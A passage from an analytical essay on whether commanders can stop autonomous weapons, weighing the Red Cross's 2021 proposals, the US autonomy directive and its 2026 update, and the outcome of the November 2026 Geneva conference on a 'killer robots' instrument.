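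Dynamic diligence does not by itself let a commander intervene during a flight. It would need a further rule on stop commands, unless the flights are short enough and the limits tight enough to make one unnecessary. It could also fail if the experts can only advise, because an analyst who finds a fault has to be able to ground the drone or reach someone who can.

### The Red Cross position

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules. It recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, and to intervene and deactivate them in time.

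This last requirement comes closest to the Čelebići test, because a captain who can deactivate a drone before it reaches the ambulance is able to prevent the crime. The words "in time" rule out a veto that takes 36 seconds to use when the operator has 20. An army that followed the recommendation also could not buy the southern army's drone, unless somebody found a way to supervise and stop it without a permanent link.

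Even this requirement would not guarantee control over every strike, because the enemy may jam the signal or the operator may notice a problem too late. The proposed limits and bans would cover some of these cases. For example, a surrendering soldier would be much safer because the weapon would not be targeting people, though he could still be inside a vehicle that it attacks.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before governments met in Geneva in November 2026, the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year, with the support of the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo.

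### What the American directive requires

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version dates from 2023. The president ordered an update in June, which was due in early September 2026. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 original.

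Tan explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" depend on the weapon and the situation, and do not require constant control. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that their government had left the phrase vague because the right level varies. The people who authorise and operate the weapon must still follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine.

A commander can exercise good judgment and still be unable to prevent what follows. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one and break the law of war in doing so, Tan considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The approval may have been sensible, but his ability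 to prevent the later attacks depends on whether he could still recall the swarm, or could have told it beforehand to turn back if the formation broke up.

The directive's technical rules come closer to providing control. Under them, a weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it should break off or get an operator's input before continuing. A commander whose drone works this way has about the same partial control as under Miller's minimum.

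Under another rule from the 2012 version, which Miller cites, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not select targets that no person has chosen. That would prevent many mistakes, but the rule doesn't cover autonomous weapons, which by definition select their own targets.

The directive also does not ban weapons that nobody can stop. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Complying with the directive therefore gives a commander material ability only to the extent that the particular weapon has limits or a stop command that would have worked.

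The new version may require more. Small Wars Journal's summary of the president's memorandum says the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. If this means that a drone must stop when its commander orders it to, he would have real control wherever the order can reach it. If it means only that nobody outside the chain may give the drone orders, he might still have no way to recall it. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations concerning censorship, bias and unauthorised surveillance, but not for war crimes.

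NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill before Congress that would write the requirement of human judgment into law without specifying what that judgment involves. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports could warn commanders about a faulty drone, but a commander would still need a way to stop it.

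### The expert group and the Geneva conference

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons had to work out elements of an international instrument and report to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026.

In April, the group's chair called for a responsible chain of command. This would help to identify the commander in charge of a drone and give him authority over its crew, but it would not give him a way to stop the drone. The chair also demanded that a weapon be unable to change its own mission significantly. This is more useful to the commander, because a limit set before launch protects people only if the drone cannot remove it. If he confines a drone to a road junction for 20 minutes, this rule would keep it there, but it would not require the army to give him a stop command or a setting that recognises ambulances.

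Shortly before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would discuss a possible basis for a future instrument. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Stanciuc reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

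On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, and the experts are to report back in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so compliance could be optional. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

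The agreement does not yet require armies to build anything into their weapons, so complying with it does not make a commander any more able to prevent a crime. Thoni said the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate. If states ban weapons that nobody can stop, the southern army's officers should not have their drone at all. If states only require human control that suits the circumstances, the army could argue that a few limits set before launch are enough, and its officers might still be unable to stop an attack on a bus.
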